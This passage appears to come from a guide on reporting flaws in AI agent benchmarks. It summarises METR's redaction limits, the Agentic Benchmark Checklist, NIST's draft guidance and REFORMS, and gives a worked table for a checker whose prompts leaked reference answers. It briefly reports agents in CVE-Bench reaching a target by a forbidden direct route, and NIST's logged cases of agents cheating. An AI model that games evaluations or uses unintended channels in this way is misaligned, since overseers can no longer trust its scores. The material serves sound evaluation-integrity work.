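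According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it. OpenAI limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so the report paraphrases others and marks each paraphrase with curly brackets.

METR also uses phrases such as "OpenAI stated" to separate what it took on trust from what it found. The investigated company still had control over the questions and the redactions, and METR admits that it weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. Because METR discloses this, readers can take it into account.

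The evaluator can report an audit of the checker in a few lines, but should say whether the auditor also wrote the harness, which calls the log covers, and what the public version leaves out. For instance, the 100 leaked payloads contain reference answers, so publishing them would create a new leak.

### What published standards ask for

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which includes several items on side channels. A benchmark should clear all old data and state before each task, isolate agents from the reference answers, and detect API interruptions and stop the evaluation. Where a flaw is unavoidable, the developers should document what they did about it and give qualitative and quantitative evidence of its effect.

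The checklist's own case study gives such evidence. In CVE-Bench, one target was a server that the agents were supposed to reach only through the website under attack, but they could also reach it directly. After the researchers blocked the direct route, the agents' success rates fell by 10%.

In 2025, none of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed satisfied every reporting item, and eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation. Some researchers have since begun to report how their work compares with the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests agents on scientific machine-learning problems, goes through the checklist's three parts and names its lack of a comparison with human researchers as its main gap.

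US government guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026, open for comment until the end of March. One of the draft's three groups of practices covers analyzing and reporting results. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, these practices include stating uncertainty and qualifying claims. In separate advice on cheating by agents, NIST recommends sharing either the transcripts or details of the configuration and review process, so that outsiders can look for problems. NIST found its own examples by searching old logs with a language model, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating that NIST reported.

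The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, does not cover the interpretation of results or evaluations of agents, for which it refers readers to the NIST draft and other documents.

REFORMS, a 2024 checklist for scientific studies that use machine learning, addresses similar problems in a different field. Its data leakage questions cover whether the researchers kept test data separate from training data and whether each input is legitimate for the task. The reference answer in the checker's payload would not be a legitimate input.

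These documents all recommend that evaluators disclose a flaw and estimate its effect, but they let the evaluator choose whether to rerun the affected tasks, drop them or mark them wrong. A report should therefore give the score under each treatment that the data allow, and say which one the evaluator chose and why. If the original score is already public, a dated correction should appear next to it, as in Anthropic's change logs.

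### A completed report for the example

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Channel | Prompt text. For questions from the older file, the checker's template inserted the whole database record, including the reference answer. |
| Check | Search of all 400 checker payloads for the reference answer, then a comparison of payloads built from the real answer key and a shifted one. |
| Result | Failed. Both methods identified the same 100 payloads. |
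| Cases affected | 100 exposed, 300 not exposed, none unknown. Rerunning the 100 with the leak closed changed 33 verdicts, against about 6 expected from the floor. |
| Score before | 310 of 400 (77.5%). |
| Score after | 281 of 400 (70.25%), with all 100 exposed questions rerun once. Dropping them gives 71.0%, and marking them wrong gives 53.25%. |
| Effect on the conclusion | We withdraw the claim that the checker beats a baseline that always returns "right" (75%). |
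| Inconclusive calls | None in the original run or the rerun. |
| Repair | The harness now builds each checker payload from three permitted fields. We planted a fourth field 20 times, and the harness removed it every time. |
| Scope and access | The audit covers the checker's calls in one run. The auditor did not write the harness. The log holds each request as it left the harness. |
| Redactions | The public log omits the 100 leaked payloads because they contain reference answers. |
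| Channels not tested | Text that the provider's servers may have added, signals through shared hardware, and all routes into the solver and the judge. |
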